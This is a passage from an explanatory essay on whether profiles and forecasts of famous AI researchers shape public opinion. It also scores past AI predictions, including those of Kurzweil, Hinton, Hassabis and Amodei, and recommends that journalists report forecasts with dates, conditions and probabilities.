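A less rigorous study used real news items built around well-known people. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of threats to humanity, tested seven items on 350 Americans, 50 per item, who rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after. Concern rose by 1.5 points after a CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and by 1.3 after an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It rose by 0.9 after a Fox News article about Hinton with "godfather" in the headline, while an Economist article on controlling AI raised it as much as the Russell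 interview did.

The Hinton article's poor result may have had little to do with Hinton. It was published by Fox News, which only 55% of its readers trusted to some degree, compared with more than 80% for the other outlets. The items also differed in length, format and argument. The study had no control group, and participants answered the same questions before and after a warning about AI, so they may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

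Being an AI scientist may not help the subject of a profile persuade the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence.

Agreement among many scientists may be more persuasive than a profile, which presents one person's view. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. A fair comparison would have to test such messages and profiles in the same experiment.

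### Does an earlier date alarm people more?

Profiles of AI researchers often include a forecast with a date. To test whether the date matters, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the 2,440 participants did not generally worry more about losing jobs when the date was closer. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not increase support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation.

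UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date may have seemed more credible than the nearer ones. If so, a near date can weaken a warning, at least when the warning comes from unnamed experts. They ran the survey in March 2024, and people who have since watched AI improve might find a near date easier to believe.

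Information can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect work, and the participants became less concerned. The effect on the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some participants moved in opposite directions.

Hearing a persuasive speaker in person seems to affect newcomers more than experts. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 listeners gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, it rose by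 12 percentage points. Of ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

This study is closer to an encounter with a charismatic person than any of the reading experiments, but it is weak evidence. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most AI researchers, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Even so, 61% of the listeners gave the same answer afterwards as before.

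Written arguments also did little to change experts' views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Each read one of four short texts: Russell's case for concern, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired news story that did not mention human-level AI. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and Aschenbrenner's account raised concern no more than the news story did.

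Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. But the comments suggest why experts resisted. One expert complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph", an objection many magazine readers would not think to raise.

### What the public expects

Decades of confident predictions have not persuaded most people in Sweden to expect human-level AI. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people there between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* About 72% thought AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans, and only 13% expected it to do so within ten years. Two-thirds thought superintelligent machines beyond human control would never arrive.

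The wording of the Swedish questionnaire probably made people more sceptical. In a 2023 survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116. The questionnaire also offered only "will" and "will not", so some of those who chose "will not" may have been merely doubtful. Only a quarter of the people invited took part.

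Nearly 83% of the same Swedes expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, most of them within ten years. Respondents evidently judged different predictions about AI separately.

Academic experts expect more from AI than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a study from Germany, compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judged possible developments, from new jobs to AI that regards humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios. The experts generally thought them more likely, less risky and more beneficial. Time's famous figures differed from the American public about which concerns matter most, but researchers who are not famous also differ from the public. Any expert optimism the press has passed on has not closed the gap between the two groups.

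Americans have come to expect more from AI and to fear it more. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that between 2021 and 2023 people came to expect AI with feelings sooner and to see AI as more of a threat. In another series of surveys, the share who named AI, without prompting, as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024. It later reached 24%, according to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which calls the method rough.

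By autumn 2026 many Americans were uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers don't show that Americans now believe the dates in the headlines, because people can be concerned about a possibility without expecting it, and polls find more worry when they name a danger than when respondents have to raise it themselves.

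### Chatbots, work, films and politicians

By 2023 people could try AI for themselves. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, a random group of whom used generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and did not feel that their own jobs were at greater risk. Direct experience may therefore offset the effect of gloomier articles.

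Chatbots can also persuade people directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI led more of them to sign real petitions and give to charity. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports from a field experiment that repeated exposure need not change people's views lastingly.

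People also draw on evidence from their own work. Arntz and colleagues found that a majority saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. People know their own jobs well but depend on reports for the rest of the economy, so the press probably has more influence on what they believe about employment overall.

There is less evidence about fiction. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one described an AI that becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans "like many movies". This answer is an expert's guess about other people's beliefs and does not measure films' effect on what people believe.

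Political leaders seem to have had less influence on opinion about AI than on many other subjects. If people took their views on AI from party leaders, left and right should differ. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that ideology did not predict support for regulation across seven countries, while seeing AI as high-risk and knowing more about it did. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also note that AI is not yet strongly polarizing in advanced democracies. That could change quickly once parties take opposing positions.

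### Why coverage and opinion can rise together

Hopeful coverage and hopeful readers often appear together, but this doesn't show which came first. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases and social media posts about language models in health from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Their tone was generally positive and became more so. The Swedish survey, from the second of those years, found great optimism about medicine.

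The coverage may have made people optimistic, or editors may have printed hopeful stories because readers already liked them. Real progress may also have impressed both journalists and the public. During the last weeks of the Swedish survey, researchers behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which would have encouraged both groups.

Comparing readers with non-readers doesn't show whether a profile changed its readers' beliefs, because people who choose a 10,000-word profile of Hinton were probably interested in AI already. Comparing opinion before and after publication is little better when other events intervene. Unprompted mentions of AI as an extinction risk rose from 7% to 12% between December 2022 and April 2023, but in those months people were also trying ChatGPT and reading about it. In the surveys of medical students,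 it is also hard to separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of everything else the students had heard.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would change only how the researcher is presented. A magazine could prepare four versions of one article, all with the same evidence and dated prediction. Two would be full profiles, with scenes and family history, and two would be plain reports of equal length. In each pair, one version would name a famous researcher and the other a little-known colleague who had really made the same forecast, so that readers weren't deceived. A control group would read about something else.

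Researchers would then ask participants how likely the event was to happen by the date, which is more precise than asking how concerned they were. They should also ask about a prediction outside the profiled researcher's field, to see whether trust earned in one subject carries over to another. They should record behaviour too, as Boffa and colleagues did by counting signatures on real online petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no sign that the messages that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Participants should answer before reading, straight afterwards and again six months later.

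Such an experiment would need many readers because the effect may be small. Suppose the aim is to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. If people's probability estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 2.5 points. With the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, comparing all the profiles with all the plain reports takes

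4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 3,100

readers, not counting the control group. Finding out whether fame matters more in a profile than in a plain report takes four times as many, or about 12,500. If half of them dropped out before the last survey, the researchers would have to start with 25,000. That is expensive but not absurd, since Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in three countries.

People in an experiment also read the articles they are assigned, whereas subscribers skip some. A magazine could measure a profile's effect on its subscribers by promoting the profile in the newsletters of a randomly chosen half, then later surveying both halves without mentioning the profile. If the promotion led an extra fifth of that half to read the profile, the profile's average effect on those extra readers would be about five times the average difference between the halves.

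Neither design would reveal much about rare but strong reactions. Hutton spent ten years filming Markram after watching a single talk, but a reaction like his would barely change an average over thousands of people.

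## How have the publicised predictions turned out?

Many of the boldest publicised predictions about AI missed their deadlines. Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, Markram that a human brain could be simulated within ten years, and Hinton that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five. But since 2022 AI has progressed faster than most experts and skilled forecasters expected, and some prominent sceptics have been as wrong as the enthusiasts.

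### How to score a prediction

To score a prediction fairly, you need the speaker's exact words, any conditions, the deadline, the resolution criterion and the stated confidence. Public remarks often lack several of these. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. Nothing could prove that sentence wrong, but he gave 60 Minutes a timeframe of about a decade, which makes the claim easier to check. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as the end of disease.

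If the forecaster gives a probability, the Brier score measures its accuracy as the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. If the answer turns out to be yes, his score will be

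(0.4 − 1)² = 0.36

and if it is no, 0.16. One such score says little about a forecaster, because events with a 40% chance do sometimes happen. Calibration only shows over many forecasts.

Easy questions can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) records that a crowd on the forecasting website gave a 0.1% chance that AI would solve one of the problems before July 2025. It didn't, so the crowd scored 0.000001, but almost anyone would have done well on that question.

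Researchers in profiles rarely state a probability. They say "probably" or "I think", so a reader can only judge the prediction as right or wrong, and someone who was barely confident is judged the same as someone who was certain.

### Twenty years away, for experts and amateurs alike

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from MIRI's database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. He classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as coming from journalists, other writers and amateurs.

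The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (34%) and 39% of the non-experts gave the most common answer, which was 16 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

A popular explanation for predictions that AI is twenty years away is that this is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala found weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, though that doesn't establish the motive. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had predicted a date within five years of their expected death.

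They had expected experts to do badly. People develop good judgement when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and a person who predicts human-level AI can do neither.

The study is weaker evidence against experts than it first appears, because it compares how far ahead people predicted, not how accurate they were. Every prediction that had come due by 2012 had failed, because nobody had built human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts could still prove more accurate. A forecast of 16 to 25 years that was wrong in 1965 may also be reasonable later. Counted from 2012, it gives 2028 to 2037, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that central estimates from prediction markets and models of computing power now fall in the 2030s.

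Muehlhauser's warning that people exaggerate early AI hype applies here too, since Armstrong and Sotala cite Darrach's unreliable Life article as an example of someone claiming AI was imminent. More cautious statements from those years are less famous. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily important thinking alone until 1980. Licklider thought this might leave 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

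### Ray Kurzweil's record

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made many more checkable predictions than most futurists. A Time cover story in February 2011 about his forecast that machine intelligence would transform human life by 2045 made him famous well beyond technology circles.

Kurzweil had graded himself a few months earlier in his essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total. Independent graders have been much harsher. When Armstrong later asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, they marked more than half as false.

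Generous marking may explain part of the gap, since a label like "essentially correct" can be applied loosely. But the two assessments covered different predictions, and those for 2019 were probably harder because they were made twice as far in advance as those for 2009.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known short-range prediction, that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", is not due yet. Armstrong and Sotala quote it as a model of clarity. To pass, a computer would have to talk with a judge who could not tell it from a person. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks mocked people who believed that the day of salvation would come in 2029, "as it has been written". The date now looks much less eccentric, since Murphy and colleagues found that leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

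### Eight recent predictions

Lists of failed AI predictions are easy to find. Keenable's *From Minsky to Musk, confident short-horizon AI forecasts keep outrunning reality* lists six failed predictions and no successful ones, and presents the disputed Minsky quotation as genuine. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions, finding one correct and four wrong. The correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which a Google DeepMind system did with 35 points out of 42.

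The table adds some quieter predictions and some that are still open.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents will join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Hassabis: no laboratory will reach human-level AI this year | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
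| Hassabis: his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 | Narrowly missed: OpenAI solved one in September |
| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis: AI might help to end disease within about a decade | April 2025 | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AI will be better than humans at everything | April 2025 | End of 2027 "or so" | Not yet due |
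| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due |

Whether Amodei's prediction about AI-written code came true depends on its exact wording. On 10 March 2025 he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", but he did not specify whether he meant code at his own company, at technology companies in general or everywhere. Keenable puts the share of code written by AI at major technology companies at 25% to 30% on the most generous public figures, and calls the measure ambiguous.

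That estimate is now out of date. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Amodei was wrong about the date, but a year later his claim was much closer to true than anyone who dismissed it as fantasy would have expected.

Altman's prediction is harder to judge because "join the workforce" could mean anything from a trial in one office to a large change in employment. Musk's is vague too, but hardly anyone thinks any AI was smarter than every human in all respects by the end of 2025.

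Hassabis's prediction about human-level AI attracted less attention. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) called him "refreshingly measured" and noted that he criticized people who hyped AI for business reasons. His prediction was also the easiest in the table to get right, since most experts would have agreed with it.

Kokotajlo's main date is a year away, but he and a co-author have checked the scenario's earlier predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. An update put it at about 75% by July. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own work, as Kurzweil did, and their figure depends on how they average the results, but they published a result that counted against them. They calculated that at 65% of the original pace, the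 scenario's leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The earliest date in Amodei's claim about jobs passed in May 2026, and the latest is in 2030. Murphy and colleagues reviewed research up to late 2025 and found that AI's overall effect on employment was still small, though some studies suggested a sharp fall in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. Amodei said only that AI "could" have this effect, so he can defend the claim whatever happens.

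### Sceptics whom later systems proved wrong

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked AI research in a 1965 paper that compared it to alchemy. *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog post that assesses the paper, credits him with seeing that the optimism of the time would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off and that computers would have great trouble with ambiguous language. He was often right for the right reasons, at a time when most experts disagreed with him.

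He was wrong to treat these difficulties as limits. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near" and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought they would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players and learned to translate ambiguous sentences.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much credit Dreyfus deserves. One called him a stopped clock because he answered "no" to every question about AI. A person who always answers "no" will usually be right on a short enough timescale. The post's author replied that Dreyfus, unlike a stopped clock, had given specific reasons.

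Brooks (2017) made the testable claim that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He may well have been right in 2017, but he used the claim to argue that AI was a long way from improving itself. Eight years later, AI was writing a large share of the code at major technology companies.

Brooks thought human-level AI was much further off than many pundits claimed, though he never called it impossible. He gave no date, so nobody can score that opinion. He also expected people to underestimate AI in the long term, and admitted that he was more conservative than others about its pace. In the same essay he ridiculed a forecast that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years, or by 2037 at the latest, and that dispute is not yet settled.

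Large groups have also been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies predictions, invited 169 people to a tournament about long-term risks. They included experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, mostly political ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

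In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel to predict the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need, and the starting point was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast and represented more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December.

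### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy to make regular forecasts about AI. In 2025 they asked the experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

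AI did it a little over a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function used to study prime numbers.

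The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Nobody has a version that people can follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages.

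Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem in 2012 to illustrate how much harder it is to predict an insight than "grind", their term for progress that comes from steady work and money. They took the hypothesis's age as a hint that a solution was probably not close. The solution came 14 years later, and the length of the proof suggests that AI can sometimes substitute an enormous amount of work for a short human insight.

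If the panel's question for 2040 resolves as "yes", the experts' Brier scores will differ widely:

| Stated probability | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 81% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 |

The most doubtful quarter of the panel will do worse than people who simply said 50%, though this is only one question, and a forecast of 30% still treats the outcome as possible. The timing is stronger evidence that the panel was too cautious. The median expert gave only about a 20% chance of it happening by 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

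The official results may make the doubters look more accurate, because the question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute reporting a solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require at least two years after publication and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland noticed this rule and put the chance of a reported solution by the end of 2027 at just 2%. If he read the question correctly, it will resolve as "no" and he will score 0.0004, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. An expert who gave 2% because they thought AI was hopeless at mathematics would get the same excellent score.

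Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no". The institute recognized the only earlier solution, a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after it was published. A similar delay would put recognition of the new proofs in 2033 or later.

The press had presented the panel as a rebuttal of the technology companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* described the panel's results accurately, and the Riemann proof doesn't settle whether superintelligent AI is near, because a system can be extraordinary at mathematics, where a computer can check its answers, without being able to run a company or cure a disease. But readers who relied on the average expert to judge the pace of AI would have been misled about mathematics within a year.

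### Does charisma, optimism or closeness to the work predict accuracy?

The people closest to the work have recently made the most accurate forecasts of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. He had reason to welcome this result, because critics had accused him of believing company hype, but he also reports that he underestimated progress himself.

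Mayland said Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems was the biggest influence on his own forecast, and that he had to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person". He gave the remark considerable weight, which is why his 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median. In this case, trusting Hassabis brought Mayland's forecast closer to what happened.

But insiders have a much worse record over longer periods. Minsky was wrong by decades, and the simulated human brain that Markram promised by 2019 still doesn't exist. Knowing what next year's system can do helps little in predicting the system of 2045. Expertise also helps less outside AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament.

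Optimists did badly in the 1960s, while pessimists have done badly since 2022. Someone who always expects rapid progress will look wise during a boom, just as Dreyfus looked wise when progress stalled. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration properly.

No study seems to have measured charisma and compared it with accuracy. Hassabis and Musk are both famous leaders of AI companies, but their records in the table differ. Armstrong and Sotala suggest better signs of a reliable expert, such as a good track record, clear predictions that others can check, and less attachment to a single theory. For forecasts by non-experts, they propose asking whether the same words would still be convincing if they came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

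Famous predictions are also a biased sample, because people remember bold forecasts and compilers often choose ones that failed. Deadlines distort the record too. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can come true before that date but can't fail until it has passed. Most early failures therefore come from predictions with short deadlines, while the long-range forecasts that have already been settled nearly always favour the optimists. The doubtful quarter of the panel could not have been proved right before 2040.

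AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its hit rate of one in five does not show how often AI leaders are right. Its settled forecasts do not include Hassabis's correct prediction that nobody would reach human-level AI in 2025.

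## How should AI capabilities and forecasts be reported?

Journalists would help readers more by printing claims about AI in a form that can be checked later, whether the speaker is an enthusiast or a sceptic, than by simply toning the claims down. Most published advice on covering AI is about avoiding hype, but most forecasters since 2022 have been too cautious, so weaker claims would have left readers worse informed.

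### What existing guides recommend

For their blog post *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, one of the most widely shared guides to reporting on AI, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University analysed more than 50 articles from five outlets, including CNN and the New York Times. One CNN story reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists. The study behind it had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. CNN didn't cite the expert who called this the real message until the end of the story.

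Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, also warn against performance figures without context. Their example is a Bloomberg story about an algorithm that predicted crime with "90% accuracy". If a crime occurred on 10% of city blocks in a given week, a program that always predicted "no crime" would be 90% accurate but useless.

Some of the checklist has aged badly. Kapoor and Narayanan criticize a 2021 New York Times article for predicting, without evidence, that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They were right to ask for evidence, but the prediction proved correct, and ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist. They also advise against implying that AI may soon act without human supervision. By April 2026, coding agents, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own, had "exploded in usefulness and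 popularity", according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group.

Kapoor later wrote a second guide with the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann and the reporter Ari Sen. The Columbia Journalism Review published it, and Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* reprints it. According to Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, they advise reporters to question a company's data and look into its labour practices.

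Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology coverage, wants reporters to be equally suspicious of warnings. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she suggests they ask who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She is openly hostile to the people she calls doomers, but her questions are fair, and reporters should ask optimists the same ones.

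Academics and commentators wrote these guides, and newsrooms may need more of their own. CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication*, a report by a working group on AI and journalism, concludes that journalists need clearer guidelines for explaining AI to the public.

MIT Technology Review tried to put such advice into practice in December 2025 in a set of articles called "Hype Correction". Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*, the magazine's own account of the project, describes an article by James O'Donnell that examines Sam Altman through his past statements, which is a good model for a profile. Another article, by Michelle Kim, asked whether AI would replace lawyers, and the magazine sums up her answer as "not yet, and maybe not ever". That answer is also a forecast, and it is no easier to check than the hype because it gives no date or probability.

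### What writers could do

A writer who reports a forecast date should state the conditions it depends on in the same sentence. A quick search would have led the BBC to the Seed profile, which reported that Henry Markram's ten-year forecast depended on much faster computers.

The same search would have turned up his forecast of a complete rat brain by 2010, which readers could have used to judge the larger promise. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru complaining that news organizations hype AI "without even looking into their archives". A fair record also includes successes, so a profile of Geoffrey Hinton should mention both his mistake about radiologists and his decades of being right about neural networks.

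Readers also need to know what the subject stands to gain, such as company shares, a pending grant, book sales or donations to a nonprofit. Nieman Lab cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, so a reporter often meets a researcher when the researcher has something to promote.

Journalists should ask everyone they interview about the future, "What would show that you were wrong, and by when?" If the person can't answer, the journalist can report that.

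Comparing a prediction with a survey shows readers how unusual the prediction is, but not whether it is wrong. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey. Writers should also give the survey's date and exact question, because Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the technology stays the same.

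A journalist can then ask why the profiled researcher disagrees with the survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can have different reasons for expecting human-level AI to take a long time. Some expect slow improvement on standard tests, while others expect fast improvement but doubt that the tests reveal much.

Writers should watch demonstrations themselves and choose some of the tasks. They should also report how many attempts the system made. If a system succeeds *n* times in a row, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

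1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system succeeds in its only trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 95%, so the pun explanation that astonished Hinton was compatible with a system that nearly always failed. After 20 successes in a row, the bound is about 14%. Joshua Rothman could have written 20 puns of his own while visiting Hinton and told readers how many the system explained.

Editors should attach corrections to the original article, so that anyone who finds the article will also see them. Marvin Minsky's denial never became as widely known as the quotation in Life. Editors can also add a note when a prediction's deadline passes.

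### Hinton's remark about radiologists, rewritten

The table turns Hinton's 2016 remark into a claim that somebody could test.

| Part of the claim | What Hinton said | A version that can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Do better" | Read a hospital's normal mix of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and write a report on each, without human help |
| Comparison group | Radiologists | 50 practising radiologists, chosen at random, who get the same scans and patient histories |
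| Resolution criterion | None | Fewer medically important errors, according to specialists who know what happened to the patients but not who wrote each report |
| Date | Five years, perhaps ten | End of 2021 and end of 2026 |
| Probability | "Completely obvious" | 60% by the first date, 90% by the second |

The probabilities in this example are invented, since only Hinton could have supplied the real ones. "Completely obvious" sounds like near certainty, but someone nearly certain of five years wouldn't add that it might be ten. An interviewer who asked him for one probability for five years and another for ten would have found out how certain he was.

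If Hinton had agreed to these terms, the New Yorker could have printed them in two sentences: "Hinton sees a 60% chance that AI will read a hospital's scans more accurately than practising radiologists by the end of 2021, and a 90% chance by the end of 2026. He would accept as proof a blind test in which AI and radiologists read the same scans."

Whether a forecast comes true depends largely on the task it names. A claim about spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays would have been much easier to fulfil. AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's prediction as missed, but under the label "Radiologists obsolete", which goes further than his words. The rewritten claim would also have failed at its first date, since he now says he was "way early". Only running the test could show whether it held at its second date.

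His advice to stop training radiologists needs a separate prediction about employment, for example that American hospitals will employ fewer radiologists at the end of 2026 than at the end of 2016. A student choosing a career in 2016 needed this prediction more than the one about accuracy. The number of American radiologists has in fact grown by about 10%.

### What researchers and laboratories could do

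Thais puts most of the responsibility on researchers because they make the first claims about a system. She asks them to describe results exactly. If a model scored well on a multiple-choice test, they should say so rather than claim it understands language. She also wants them to estimate the uncertainty in their results, as other scientists do.

Laboratories should publish the conditions of each test, including who chose the tasks, how many attempts the system had and whether its training data could have included the answers. Outsiders need these details to judge what a score means. Thais recalls that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition test and used the result in its marketing.

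Researchers can also report their results separately from their hopes. In a 1958 article, Frank Rosenblatt made exact, modest predictions about squares and circles and also announced the birth of a thinking machine. If he had put the announcement under its own heading, with a date and a probability, reporters would have found it harder to confuse it with the predictions.

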